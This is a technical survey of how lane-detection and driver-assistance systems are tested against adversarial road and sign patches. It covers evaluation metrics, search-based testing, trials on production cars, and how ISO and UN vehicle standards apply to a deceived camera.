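The standard scores for lane detection come from the 2017 TuSimple competition. Accuracy is the share of sampled points at which the detected line is within 20 pixels of the line that a person has marked:

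Accuracy = Σᵢ tpᵢ ÷ |H|

H is the set of sampled image rows, and tpᵢ is 1 if the detected point in row i is close enough and 0 if it isn't. The other score, F1, treats a whole detected line as correct if its accuracy is above 85%:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

Precision is the share of detected lines that are correct, and recall is the share of real lines that the model found.

Neither score depends on where the car would go. If a model places both lines 25 pixels too far out, its accuracy is zero, but the car stays centred because the midpoint between the lines is still correct. If it shifts both lines 15 pixels to the left, its accuracy is 100%, but the car moves left. Distant points also count as much as near ones, although near points matter more for steering.

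Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, therefore measured how far the car would drift:

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ|, for all frames t up to T

Lₜ is the car's sideways position at frame t, Cₜ is the centre of the lane at that point, and T is 20 frames, or one second. The researchers connected the four lane detectors from their workshop paper to OpenPilot's steering control and ran 100 one-second clips, with and without a road patch.

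| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Drift, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Drift, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet's accuracy was 15 points below SCNN's, yet it kept the car just as close to the centre of the lane. Under attack, SCNN had the highest accuracy, but the car drifted least with PolyLaneNet.

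Sato and Chen also calculated the correlation between accuracy and drift across the clips for each model. Without an attack, it was between −0.57 and −0.65. They take this as a sign that improvements in accuracy may have made driving worse. That interpretation seems backwards, because drift is an error and a useful accuracy score should fall as drift rises.

A lane detector's accuracy on attacked images barely predicts how far the car will drift. Under attack, the correlation between accuracy and drift was between −0.27 and +0.08. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in drift that accuracy accounts for, which was at most 7% with an attack and 32% to 42% without one.

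Simulating a whole drive is too slow to repeat throughout a network's training, so Sato and Chen also propose a score that needs only one camera image:

PSLD = (1 ÷ Tₚ) × max |L̃ₜ − Cₜ|, for frames 1 to Tₚ

To compute the score, a simulated car steers by the detected lane for one frame and then follows the true lane centre. L̃ₜ is the car's simulated position, and Tₚ is the number of frames simulated. The score's correlation with the full drift measurement was 0.93 to 0.97 under attack and 0.38 to 0.93 without an attack. The attacked images came from a full simulation in which the car had already begun to drift, which may account for part of the high correlation under attack.

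In the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, Sato and Chen report training the models further on 100 clips from the same collection of drives. PolyLaneNet's drift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 metres without an attack but rose from 0.38 to 0.54 metres with one. SCNN then drifted slightly less than PolyLaneNet under attack, at 0.52 metres, although Sato and Chen still call PolyLaneNet the most robust. A developer who tested only ordinary driving would have seen the extra training as an improvement.

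### What each kind of test leaves out

Drift indicates crash risk more directly than accuracy does, but it doesn't show whether the car would brake or whether anything is in the next lane. Researchers use five main kinds of test, which differ in how much of the system they include.

| Test | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | The network's output | Steering, movement and all later frames |
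| Replayed drives with a motion model | Steering, and camera views that shift as the car drifts | Braking, and reactions from other traffic |
| Closed-loop simulation | Steering, braking, several functions, moving traffic and a simulated driver | Real cameras and tyres, and usually the carmaker's own software |
| Trace injection in a real car | Real steering and brakes, and the factory safety functions | Whether a physical attack would cause the injected error |
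| Physical attack on a test track | Everything from the printed pattern to the car's response | High speeds, dense traffic and, in practice, large numbers of runs |

The drift measurements above come from replayed drives. Sato and Chen took the car's speed from the human driver's recording, so emergency braking could not have changed the result. Other vehicles also move as recorded, and the simulated car can't hit them. Researchers can therefore use replayed drives to count lane departures, but not side collisions or missed braking. The motion model also leaves out mass and tyre stiffness, which affect how a real car responds to a sudden swerve.

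Trace injection can make a car's factory functions look more reliable than they are. In the Camry trials, the researchers gave OpenPilot false lane lines while Toyota's own sensors had a normal view of the road. This is a fair test only if a real patch would mislead OpenPilot but not the factory camera.

The tests work best in sequence. A physical test can measure the size of the error a patch causes and identify which outputs it affects. Simulation or trace injection can then show what an error of that size does to the car. The result is reliable only to the extent that the simulated or injected error matches the one measured in the physical test.

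### Searching for failures between functions

Testing functions together multiplies the number of cases. SafeDrive, a self-driving system from the company IEE, has adaptive cruise control, emergency braking, a separate braking function for pedestrians, and traffic-sign recognition. Each test scene has nine variables, including the speeds of the two cars, the pedestrian's path and the thickness of the fog. Ten settings for each variable would produce a billion scenes, which would take about 1,900 years to simulate at one minute each.

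In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) used a guided search called FITEST to look for dangerous scenes. They count an interaction failure when the combined system breaks a safety rule but the function responsible for that rule does not break it when run alone in the same scene.

In SafeDrive, an integration component handles arbitration. Its code has many branches, each for a particular kind of conflict between functions. FITEST pairs every branch with every safety rule, such as "no collision with pedestrians", and treats each pair as a separate objective. For each pair, it looks for a scene in which the component runs the branch, replaces the responsible function's command with a less safe one, and breaks the rule. A score Ω measures how close a scene comes:

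- Ω = B + 2 if the branch has not run
- Ω = U + 1 if the branch has run but the component has not passed on a less safe command
- Ω = F if both have happened

B measures how far the scene is from triggering the branch, U measures how much safer the component's command is than the one the function requested, and F measures how far the car is from breaking the rule. Each is scaled between 0 and 1, and a score of zero means the search has found a candidate failure.

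Suppose the pedestrian function requests 80% braking. If the component applies 90%, the command is safer than requested and U is above zero. If it applies only 40% because another function has priority, U is zero, and the search can concentrate on F, which in this case is the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a varied set of random scenes, as many as there are objectives.
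2. Simulate every scene and calculate its score for each objective.
3. Save any scene that scores zero, and remove that objective from the search.
4. For each remaining objective, keep the scene with the lowest score.
5. Combine and alter the kept scenes to make new ones, correct impossible values (such as a lead vehicle that starts behind the car), and return to step 2.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested two versions of SafeDrive with different arbitration rules. They compared the full score with two simpler ones, running each search for 12 hours and repeating it 20 times. The table shows the average number of interaction failures found.

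| What guided the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and safety rules | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, safety rules and less safe commands | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All the searches ran every branch of the arbitration code, so complete code coverage in a test report is poor evidence that the arbitration is safe. IEE's engineers reviewed four of the failures, confirmed that they were previously unknown interactions, and found ways to change the rules. In 2020, Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues turned to repairing such failures automatically in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*.

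The method assumes that harder braking and gentler acceleration are always safer. Steering commands can't be ranked this way, because whether steering left is safe depends on what is to the left. Adapting the search to lane centering would require a definition of "less safe" that accounts for the neighbouring lane. The search also needs access to the arbitration code, which outside researchers rarely have for a commercial car.

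FITEST did not include attacks, but a tester could add the size, start time and duration of a perception error to the values that describe a scene. The search would then look for the error that does the most harm in a given situation.

*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a search for errors in how OpenPilot merges camera and radar data, using 500 simulations per search by default. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced a program that learns by trial and error how to change the traffic during a run. In a replication, *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the program did about as well as random changes when it tried to break several safety rules at once, partly because it earned high rewards for rules that were almost impossible to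 break. New search methods therefore need to be compared with random search.

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, search for interactions between vehicles rather than between functions in one car. In their opening example, an automated car avoids a vehicle that follows a fixed program. When both vehicles are automated, with the same starting points and destinations as before, they collide because each reacts to the other. Their search produced a wider variety of interactions than existing methods did. A test of lane centering should therefore let a vehicle alongside brake or swerve, as a real one would.

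Search methods can miss rare but severe failures, according to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the system has none.

### Testing lane centering with a vehicle alongside

A known hazard can be tested more systematically. Suppose engineers want to know whether a road patch could push a lane-centering car into a vehicle alongside. In simulation, the car travels at 50 mph in a 3.6-metre lane behind a slower vehicle, and the patch is designed to steer it left. A sound test would vary at least the following:

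| What varies | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | No patch, plain patch, adversarial patch | 3 |
| Left lane | Empty, or a vehicle alongside | 2 |
| Functions and sensing | Every combination of lane centering, cruise control and emergency braking, with shared or independent sensing | 12 |
| Driver | No reaction, or a reaction after 1, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 seconds | 5 |

Three functions that can each be on or off make eight combinations. Emergency braking is on in four of these, and each of the four must be tested with each of the two kinds of sensing, making 12 in total. The whole design has 360 combinations. Running each one 20 times for 20 seconds takes 40 hours of simulated driving, which is practical.

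Runs without a patch show how the system drives normally. They are essential because, in the workshop study by Sato and Chen, 5% to 30% of the replayed drives failed even without an attack. Runs with a plain patch show whether any visible repair has the same effect as the adversarial pattern.

When lane centering or cruise control is off, a simple controller that is given the correct lane position or distance should take over its task. Every combination of the two functions should start from the same set of positions. Engineers can then compare matching runs to separate side collisions that lane centering causes on its own from those that happen only when cruise control is also on, for instance because it accelerates the car, as it did in Mountain View.

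Simulations can easily misrepresent shared sensing. Runs that falsify only the path's curvature, as some by Chen and colleagues did, can't show how much an independent sensor would help against a patch that also changes the distance estimate. Some runs should therefore pass images of the actual patch through the network to find out which outputs change together.

The test should count three outcomes separately:

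- Lane departure: part of the car crosses the lane line.
- Side collision: the car touches the vehicle alongside.
- Missed braking: emergency braking doesn't start although it would have started with the correct distance. A second copy of the braking function, given the true distance but not connected to the brakes, can serve as the reference.

Chen and colleagues put lane departures and side collisions in one category, so their figures can't show how often a drifting car would hit something. A simulation should continue after the car leaves its lane, so that it records any collision that follows. Testers should count needless braking separately and include a following vehicle in the scene.

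Twenty runs per combination are enough to find large effects. But a failure that occurs in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 20, and a rise from six collisions to nine could easily be random. Engineers would need to repeat the most important combinations more often. With 100 runs, a failure that occurs 3% of the time has about the same 5% chance of never appearing.

Tests should also cover a range of starting gaps, from comfortable ones to those where a collision is barely avoidable. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that involved industry practitioners, discusses a method that uses a car's braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest scenes it could physically manage. The practitioners rated the method highly because differences between systems show most clearly near that limit. However, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that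 a system that passes a critical test may still fail a less critical one. The tables of unsafe situations used in hazard analysis can help testers decide when to begin the attack.

### Sign attacks on four production cars

Even a thorough simulation of OpenPilot can't show how a carmaker's closed system would respond. Researchers have tested attacks on traffic-sign recognition in several production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled a commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that such attacks rarely carry over from one system to another.

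Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed patches against two publicly available networks. They put the patches on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to hide the signs from the cars. They used three published attack methods and the signs that each car could recognise, which gave 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

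Two of the 30 combinations worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for their patches on other networks. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while one with a rate of 18.9% hid a stop sign from one of the cars every time.

The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine, so they provide little evidence about faster driving or poor light. Three runs per combination is also very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three about 6% of the time. But the attacks failed in all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations, which makes a generally high success rate very unlikely.

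### How remembered signs change the odds

To find out why, Wang and colleagues then parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These three kept the detection until they passed the sign's position, however long that took.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the patch has to work every time the car could detect it. It makes it easier to create a false sign, because one detection is enough. If a car has m chances to detect and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability fⱼ at chance j, the overall success rates are:

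Hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The car has m = d ÷ (vt) chances to store a detection, where d is the distance at which it first detects the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. At 25 mph, with a detection distance of 30 metres and a storage time of half a second, it has about five chances. An attack with a 50% success rate at each chance would hide a real sign in 3.1% of cases and create a false one in 96.9%.

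An attack's average success rate over single images can obscure how rarely it works at close range or against a car with memory. Even with full knowledge of the network, one hiding attack had an average success rate of 56.8% at distances up to 30 metres, but only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. Its calculated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%.

Memory is only a possible explanation for the results on the four cars. Both successful attacks were against a car that remembered stop signs, while the car without this memory resisted all six attacks it faced. The formulas also treat each chance as independent, so if a patch that works at one distance usually works at the next, hiding a sign would be easier than they suggest.

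The sign results can't be converted into a success rate for road patches. A stop sign stays in one place, so one correct detection remains useful until the car reaches it. Lane centering needs a new estimate of the lane in every frame because old estimates soon become outdated. For emergency braking, the effect of an attack depends on what the system stores. Storing a real obstacle would make it harder for a brief attack to hide that obstacle, but if the system stores a false one, the car might brake long after the attack has ended.

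## Which engineering standards cover a deceived sensor

Carmakers decide which hazards to analyse and test largely by following engineering standards. Four standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to false perception, including one written jointly with SAE International, an association of engineers. Each standard covers a different cause of harm, so a carmaker's duty to deal with a deceived camera depends partly on how its engineers classify the deception.

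Suppose someone alters a road surface, and a car using lane centering steers across the lane line and hits a parked car. Its emergency braking never activates. Engineers examine the car and find nothing broken. The camera captured the road accurately, the network ran as trained, and the brakes would have worked if the software had applied them.

| Standard | What it covers | Does it cover the altered road? |
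|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | No, because nothing malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that perform inadequately without a fault | Unclear: it includes the car's surroundings but excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of the car's electronics | Unclear: the attacker never gains access to those electronics |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors by AI in the car | Partly: it covers the false output, but its scope doesn't mention attacks |

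### ISO 26262: hazards from malfunctions

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers the interaction of such systems but not their nominal performance, meaning how well they perform when working as specified. The altered road exposes poor nominal performance, which the standard does not cover.

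*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers weaknesses such as a network mistaking a dirty patch for a bend in the lane. An engineer could call this a design fault, and ISO accepts that such weaknesses could be regarded as systematic faults. It still assigns them to ISO 21448 because ISO 26262 is written on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it behaves as intended.

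A third edition of ISO 26262 is in development, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on one draft, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope still excludes nominal performance.

### How a shared camera changes the safety rating

Engineers use ISO 26262 to decide how rigorously to develop each function, including emergency braking. They rate every hazard by how severe the harm could be (severity, S1 to S3), how often the driving situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4) and how easily people could avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. As a shortcut, engineers can add the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything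 lower needs only ordinary quality management.

The standard provides this method but no fixed rating for emergency braking. The next table gives a made-up example in which emergency braking fails to respond to a stopped car because a sensor has malfunctioned.

| | Emergency braking has its own sensor | Emergency braking shares lane centering's camera |
|---|---|---|
| What the malfunction affects | Emergency braking | Emergency braking and steering |
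| Severity | S3 (life-threatening) | S3 |
| Exposure | E2 (uncommon situation) | E2 |
| Controllability | C2 (at least 90% of drivers cope) | C3 (fewer than 90% cope) |
| Rating | ASIL A | ASIL B |

Sharing the camera raises the hazard rating because the driver may have to brake and correct the steering at the same time. Engineers usually rate hazards early in development, so they should revisit the rating after any later decision to share a camera to save money.

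The camera's rating also depends on the functions that share it. If one needs ASIL A and the other needs ASIL C, the camera and any shared software must meet ASIL C unless engineers can show that the parts serving the lower-rated function cannot disturb the rest. The ISO 26262 term for this is "coexistence of elements."

The largest effect is on redundancy. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between two elements, so that two ASIL B elements together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. A carmaker might try to divide "do not steer into an obstacle" between lane centering and emergency braking. The division is valid only if the two are sufficiently independent, which engineers have to establish by analyzing dependent failures. These include common-cause failures, such as the failure of a shared camera, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's. If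 both functions rely on a single camera and network, the division is not justified, and the shared parts have to meet ASIL D themselves.

Chen and colleagues found that emergency braking prevented far fewer accidents when it used the same false distance as cruise control. The errors came from a simulated attack, but this analysis should reveal the same dependence on shared distance data.

A higher rating would not stop the attack itself. ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one random hardware failure that violates an ASIL D safety goal per 100 million hours of operation. A camera could meet that target and still deliver an accurate image of an adversarial patch. The dependent-failure analysis is more useful because it identifies which functions would receive the same wrong estimate, whatever the cause.

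### ISO 21448: inadequate performance without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, so it covers both functions in the example. ISO lists typical causes of hazards, including a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and its lack of robustness to variations in sensor input. ISO says these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

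The standard distinguishes a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or in the system's performance, from a triggering condition, which is the circumstance that exposes it. In the example, the insufficiency is the network's tendency to follow a false lane, and the triggering condition is the altered road. Emergency braking may also have an insufficiency if its specification never required it to react to objects beside the lane.

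If engineers accepted the altered road as a triggering condition, they would have to:

- look for other conditions that mislead the camera, the planner or the brakes;
- judge whether the car's response is acceptable, and if not, improve the system, restrict its use or hand control to the driver;
- test sensing, planning and actuation separately, then the integrated system;
- estimate the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios;
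- keep watching for problems once customers are driving the car.

It is less certain whether they have to accept it. The official scope on ISO's website excludes "cybersecurity threats" and also feature abuse, which means deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives the example of a substitute hand that makes a car falsely detect hands on the wheel. The feature abuse exclusion seems aimed at people who defeat their own car's safeguards, not at a stranger who alters a road.

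The cybersecurity exclusion is harder to interpret because its wording changed. The draft excluded "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities", while the published scope excludes "cybersecurity threats", which is apparently broader. However, an overview table in the published standard keeps the narrower phrase and assigns such attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. The same table assigns effects of the car's surroundings, such as weather, other road users and passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. A road surface is passive infrastructure, but the table doesn't specify which standard applies when someone has deliberately altered it.

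The next edition may not settle the question either. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, and the listed scope keeps both exclusions word for word. The draft is at an early stage, so the committee could still change the text.

### Why frequency is a poor measure of an attack

Even if engineers include the altered road, the usual SOTIF evidence is poorly suited to it. They can estimate how often a natural triggering condition occurs, multiply that by the chance that it leads to harm, and compare the result with an acceptable level of risk. Test driving supports the estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a hazard occurs less than once in 10 million kilometres, a carmaker needs about 30 million kilometres of driving in which it never occurs.

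Those kilometres would probably include worn paint, tyre marks and road repairs, but no pattern optimised against that car's network. An attack happens when a person decides to carry it out, so past driving can't predict how often attacks will occur. If 1,000 vulnerable cars a day passed a patch as effective as the Dirty Road Patch was on recorded drives, about 975 would leave their lane each day until someone noticed.

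SOTIF work would still partly reduce the danger. A network made robust to the road damage and tyre marks in *LanEvil* would probably also be harder to attack with a crude drawn line, but there is little reason to expect the same protection against an optimised pattern.

### ISO/SAE 21434: attacks on the car's electronics

ISO/SAE 21434 uses the feasibility of an attack instead of frequency. It covers cybersecurity from a system's design to its decommissioning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) describes the standard as legally voluntary but increasingly a de facto requirement, partly because of the UN's vehicle cybersecurity rules, chiefly Regulation 155.

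The central method of ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers identify what needs protection, such as the integrity of a steering command, and what could happen if an attacker compromised it. They rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then trace the routes of attack and rate how feasible each one is, often by considering the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept it.

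In a threat analysis, the altered road would have a severe impact on safety, but its feasibility is more debatable. Sato and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, which would lower the feasibility rating for a closed system. But the road is public, and the attacker needs no access to any car. A carmaker that rated the attack as barely feasible could accept the risk without changing the design, so including the attack in the threat analysis doesn't guarantee a defence.

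The standard clearly covers the attack by Zhou and colleagues, who altered camera images inside the car's computer. The altered road is a harder case because cybersecurity engineers normally protect the integrity of data, and here the data is intact. The camera image accurately shows the altered road, so encryption and message authentication would not detect the attack. On this reading, the attacker has exploited a weakness in perception but no vulnerability in the electronics.

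The standard can also reasonably be read as covering a deceived sensor. Its scope, as ISO words it, takes in a vehicle's electronic systems "including their components and interfaces". A camera is an interface through which the outside world supplies data, and a network that responds to a chosen pattern with a chosen error has a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The attacker corrupts the lane estimate, which needs protection as much as the image does. This reading depends on treating a sensor's view as an interface, but it fits the purpose of the standard better, since the harm is deliberate and a threat analysis can assess deliberate harm.

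The second edition is unlikely to resolve the matter soon. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the joint working group, told an industry audience that the scope would not change. The group plans to leave out systems external to the vehicle but to clarify how the vehicle's cybersecurity relates to them. A road surface isn't an electronic system, so this plan neither includes nor excludes it. Krzeszewski expected work to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

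Two companion documents may be published earlier. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gives early 2026 as the expected date for both. PAS 8475 sets out assurance levels, which scale the rigour of cybersecurity work, and a way to set targets for attack feasibility. TR 8477 covers cybersecurity testing. A feasibility target could be useful here because a carmaker would have to decide how difficult it should be to deceive the camera.

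### ISO/PAS 8800: errors by a neural network

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in safety-related vehicle systems. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard. Its scope includes unsafe behaviour due to inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements.

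A false lane estimate is an inadequate output whatever caused it. The scope has no exclusion for cybersecurity, and it neither expressly includes nor excludes deliberate alteration. Developers who include it would need to write requirements for the network's behaviour, check whether the training data represents the conditions the network will meet, test the network and the whole AI system, and build an assurance argument (an evidence-backed case that the remaining risk is acceptable). After release, they would also collect field data and decide when to retrain the network.

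ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other vehicle-level standards. If the engineers who use those standards don't consider a road altered to deceive the sensor, the AI developers may never receive a requirement about it. ISO/PAS 8800 also avoids detailed requirements for safe AI because the technology is changing quickly and its uses vary widely. It does not focus on the details of deep neural networks, the type of AI that these attacks deceive.

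ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO lists two preliminary follow-on projects as abandoned, so the form of the revision isn't yet clear.

### Whether using the standards together closes the gap

One can argue that the standards leave a gap, because each team has a plausible reason to pass the altered road to another. The functional-safety team finds no malfunction and refers the case to the SOTIF team. The SOTIF team refers it to cybersecurity because someone altered the road deliberately. The cybersecurity team finds no intrusion, treats the road as part of the surroundings, and sends the case back to SOTIF. All three teams can therefore follow a defensible reading of their standards without analysing the hazard.

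A camera can't detect whether a careless road crew or an attacker made a misleading mark, and the car needs the same protection against both. But the reason for the mark may determine which team studies it and whether that team measures the risk by how often such marks occur or by how feasible an attack is.

The counterargument is that these standards were meant to be used together. ISO calls functional safety and cybersecurity complementary, and carmakers often apply ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 together. Itemis notes in *ISO/SAE 21434* that hazard analysis and threat analysis have the same system scope. ISO 21448 would then cover the weakness in perception, ISO/SAE 21434 the attacker who exploits it, and ISO 26262 the dependence between lane centering and emergency braking. A company that combined these findings could fully describe the crash in the example.

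This argument is more convincing about what carmakers can do than about what they must do. Analyses of the same system can still rest on different assumptions. In the threat analysis, the cybersecurity team might count emergency braking as protection against a steering attack, while the functional-safety analysis shows that both functions use the same camera. Unless the teams compare results, the cybersecurity team would underestimate the attack's impact. A carmaker could close this gap with an internal rule that assigns every false perception to a named team regardless of its cause, but none of the four published scopes contains such a rule.

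### Functions from different teams and suppliers

All four documents recognise that parts affect one another, but ISO 26262 covers failures that spread from one part to another in the most detail. Besides the dependent-failure analysis, it has requirements for dividing development between companies, managing changes, integrating and testing systems, and validating the safety of the whole vehicle. This work could expose many interactions, but engineers who test only malfunctions would miss cases where an emergency brake stays inactive as designed.

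ISO 21448 extends the analysis to functions that are working without a fault. ISO gives the example of a parking brake that activates while automated driving is on. Lane centering and cruise control interacted in a similar way in the Mountain View crash. The standard's tests of the integrated system are the natural place to look for such interactions.

According to itemis, a carmaker and its supplier record their cybersecurity duties in an interface agreement. A camera supplier may know how easily its network can be deceived but not whether the carmaker also uses the network's output for emergency braking. The carmaker knows how it uses the output but may not know how vulnerable the network is. Krzeszewski says that an SAE task force is working on how companies in the supply chain exchange threat-analysis information, and that the next edition of ISO/SAE 21434 should include guidance for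 suppliers that have only partial information.

OpenPilot fits poorly into this arrangement because its developer and Toyota had not worked together on the combination tested in the Camry trials, where OpenPilot's lane centering ran alongside Toyota's emergency braking. ISO excludes intentional alterations to a system's operation from foreseeable misuse, so Toyota could argue that ISO 21448 did not require it to analyse a device that an owner had added. Much of the evidence on function interaction therefore comes from a combination that perhaps neither company was expected to assess.

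### Analysing safety and security together

A joint analysis starts from the dangerous outcome and considers both accidental and deliberate causes, which avoids the argument over scope. Georg Macher and colleagues published an early method, SAHARA, in 2015. Engineers using it rate each threat by its severity and by the resources and knowledge an attacker needs, then include the threats that could endanger people in the ISO 26262 hazard analysis. William Young and Nancy Leveson's STPA-Sec extends STPA to deliberate disruption, so engineers can ask why a car might steer left beside another vehicle before they decide whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

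Berdich and Groza, in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, connect security to safety through simulation. They argue that research on intrusion detection has largely failed to establish what happens to a car when a detector misses an attack. Some detectors they surveyed miss under 3% of malicious messages, while others miss almost half in the hardest cases. Their method works as follows:

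1. Model cruise control or emergency braking, including the messages that its control units exchange.
2. Add an attacker who repeats old messages, blocks the network or sends random values.
3. Simulate the drive on the assumption that some of these messages go undetected.
4. Use the collision speed and injury data to rate the severity according to ISO 26262.
5. Work out how many attacks the detector must catch, and redesign it if it falls short.

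In the cruise-control scenario, a second car moves into the gap ahead and out again. The emergency-braking scenario is a test from Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating organisation, in which a child runs into the road from behind parked cars. The paper also examines plausibility checks, which reject values that make no physical sense, as a way to catch more attacks.

The attacks in this study act on the car's internal network, not its view of the road, but engineers could apply the same reasoning to a false distance estimate. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 8 m/s² needs 11.2 metres to stop, so it just avoids a pedestrian if it starts braking at that distance. If a 5-metre overestimate delays braking until the pedestrian is 6.2 metres away, the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 mph. Engineers can rate the severity from that speed, and the rating indicates how reliably the car must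 detect 5-metre errors.

A detector that misses 5% of unrelated malicious network messages will rarely miss ten in a row. But an adversarial patch looks similar in successive camera frames, so a detector that misses it once may keep missing it. Engineers should therefore measure how often a detector misses a patch for an entire drive past it, rather than how often it misses the patch in a single frame.

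Berdich and Groza simulate cruise control and emergency braking in separate models, each with its own scenario. To cover the altered road, engineers would have to combine lane centering and emergency braking in one model and feed both the same false camera estimate. The model would also have to include how the car's sideways movement changes what emergency braking must respond to.

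## What vehicle regulations and safety ratings require

ISO standards are voluntary, but a carmaker can't legally sell a car that breaks a binding vehicle regulation. Separate regulations cover steering, emergency braking and cybersecurity, so several may apply when a car follows a false lane line towards another vehicle.

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations use type approval, in which an authority checks a model before it goes on sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can buy and test them afterwards.

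| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Steering, including basic lane centering | In force |
| UN Regulation 152 | Emergency braking in cars and vans | In force since January 2020 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity management | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems | In force since September 2024, with more amendments under way |
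| FMVSS 127 (US) | Emergency braking and forward collision warning | Compliance due in September 2029; NHTSA has proposed 2031 |
| GB 47955-2026 (China) | Level 2 systems | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| GB 39901-2025 (China) | Emergency braking | Takes effect on 1 January 2028 |

### How hard lane centering may steer

UN Regulation 79 limits how sharply a lane-centering system may turn a passenger car. The sideways acceleration may not exceed 3 m/s², and it may not build up faster than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. In the main test, the car follows a curve at close to its maximum sideways acceleration and must not cross a lane marking.

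These limits keep steering smooth, but they would not stop the road-patch attack. A car that starts straight and turns as hard as the limits allow reaches a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds, having moved 0.18 metres sideways. It reaches the edge of a highway lane, 0.735 metres away, about one second after it starts to turn. The road-patch attack took about 0.9 seconds to do the same on recorded drives, so a car could obey the limits and still leave its lane almost as quickly.

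The regulation also requires a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without the driver's hands on the wheel. This helps when a driver has stopped supervising, but a car at 50 mph can travel about 335 metres before the warning appears.

### Regulation 171 and Level 2 systems

Regulation 79 was too narrow for newer systems that change lanes or follow a route. According to UNECE (2024), the UN commission that oversees these rules, Regulation 171 covers these systems and sets minimum requirements for any "driver control assistance system". The driver stays responsible throughout. The regulation took effect on 22 September 2024, and the EU published it in its Official Journal as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). GlobalAutoRegs records that an amendment adjusted Regulation 79 to fit the new rule on the same day.

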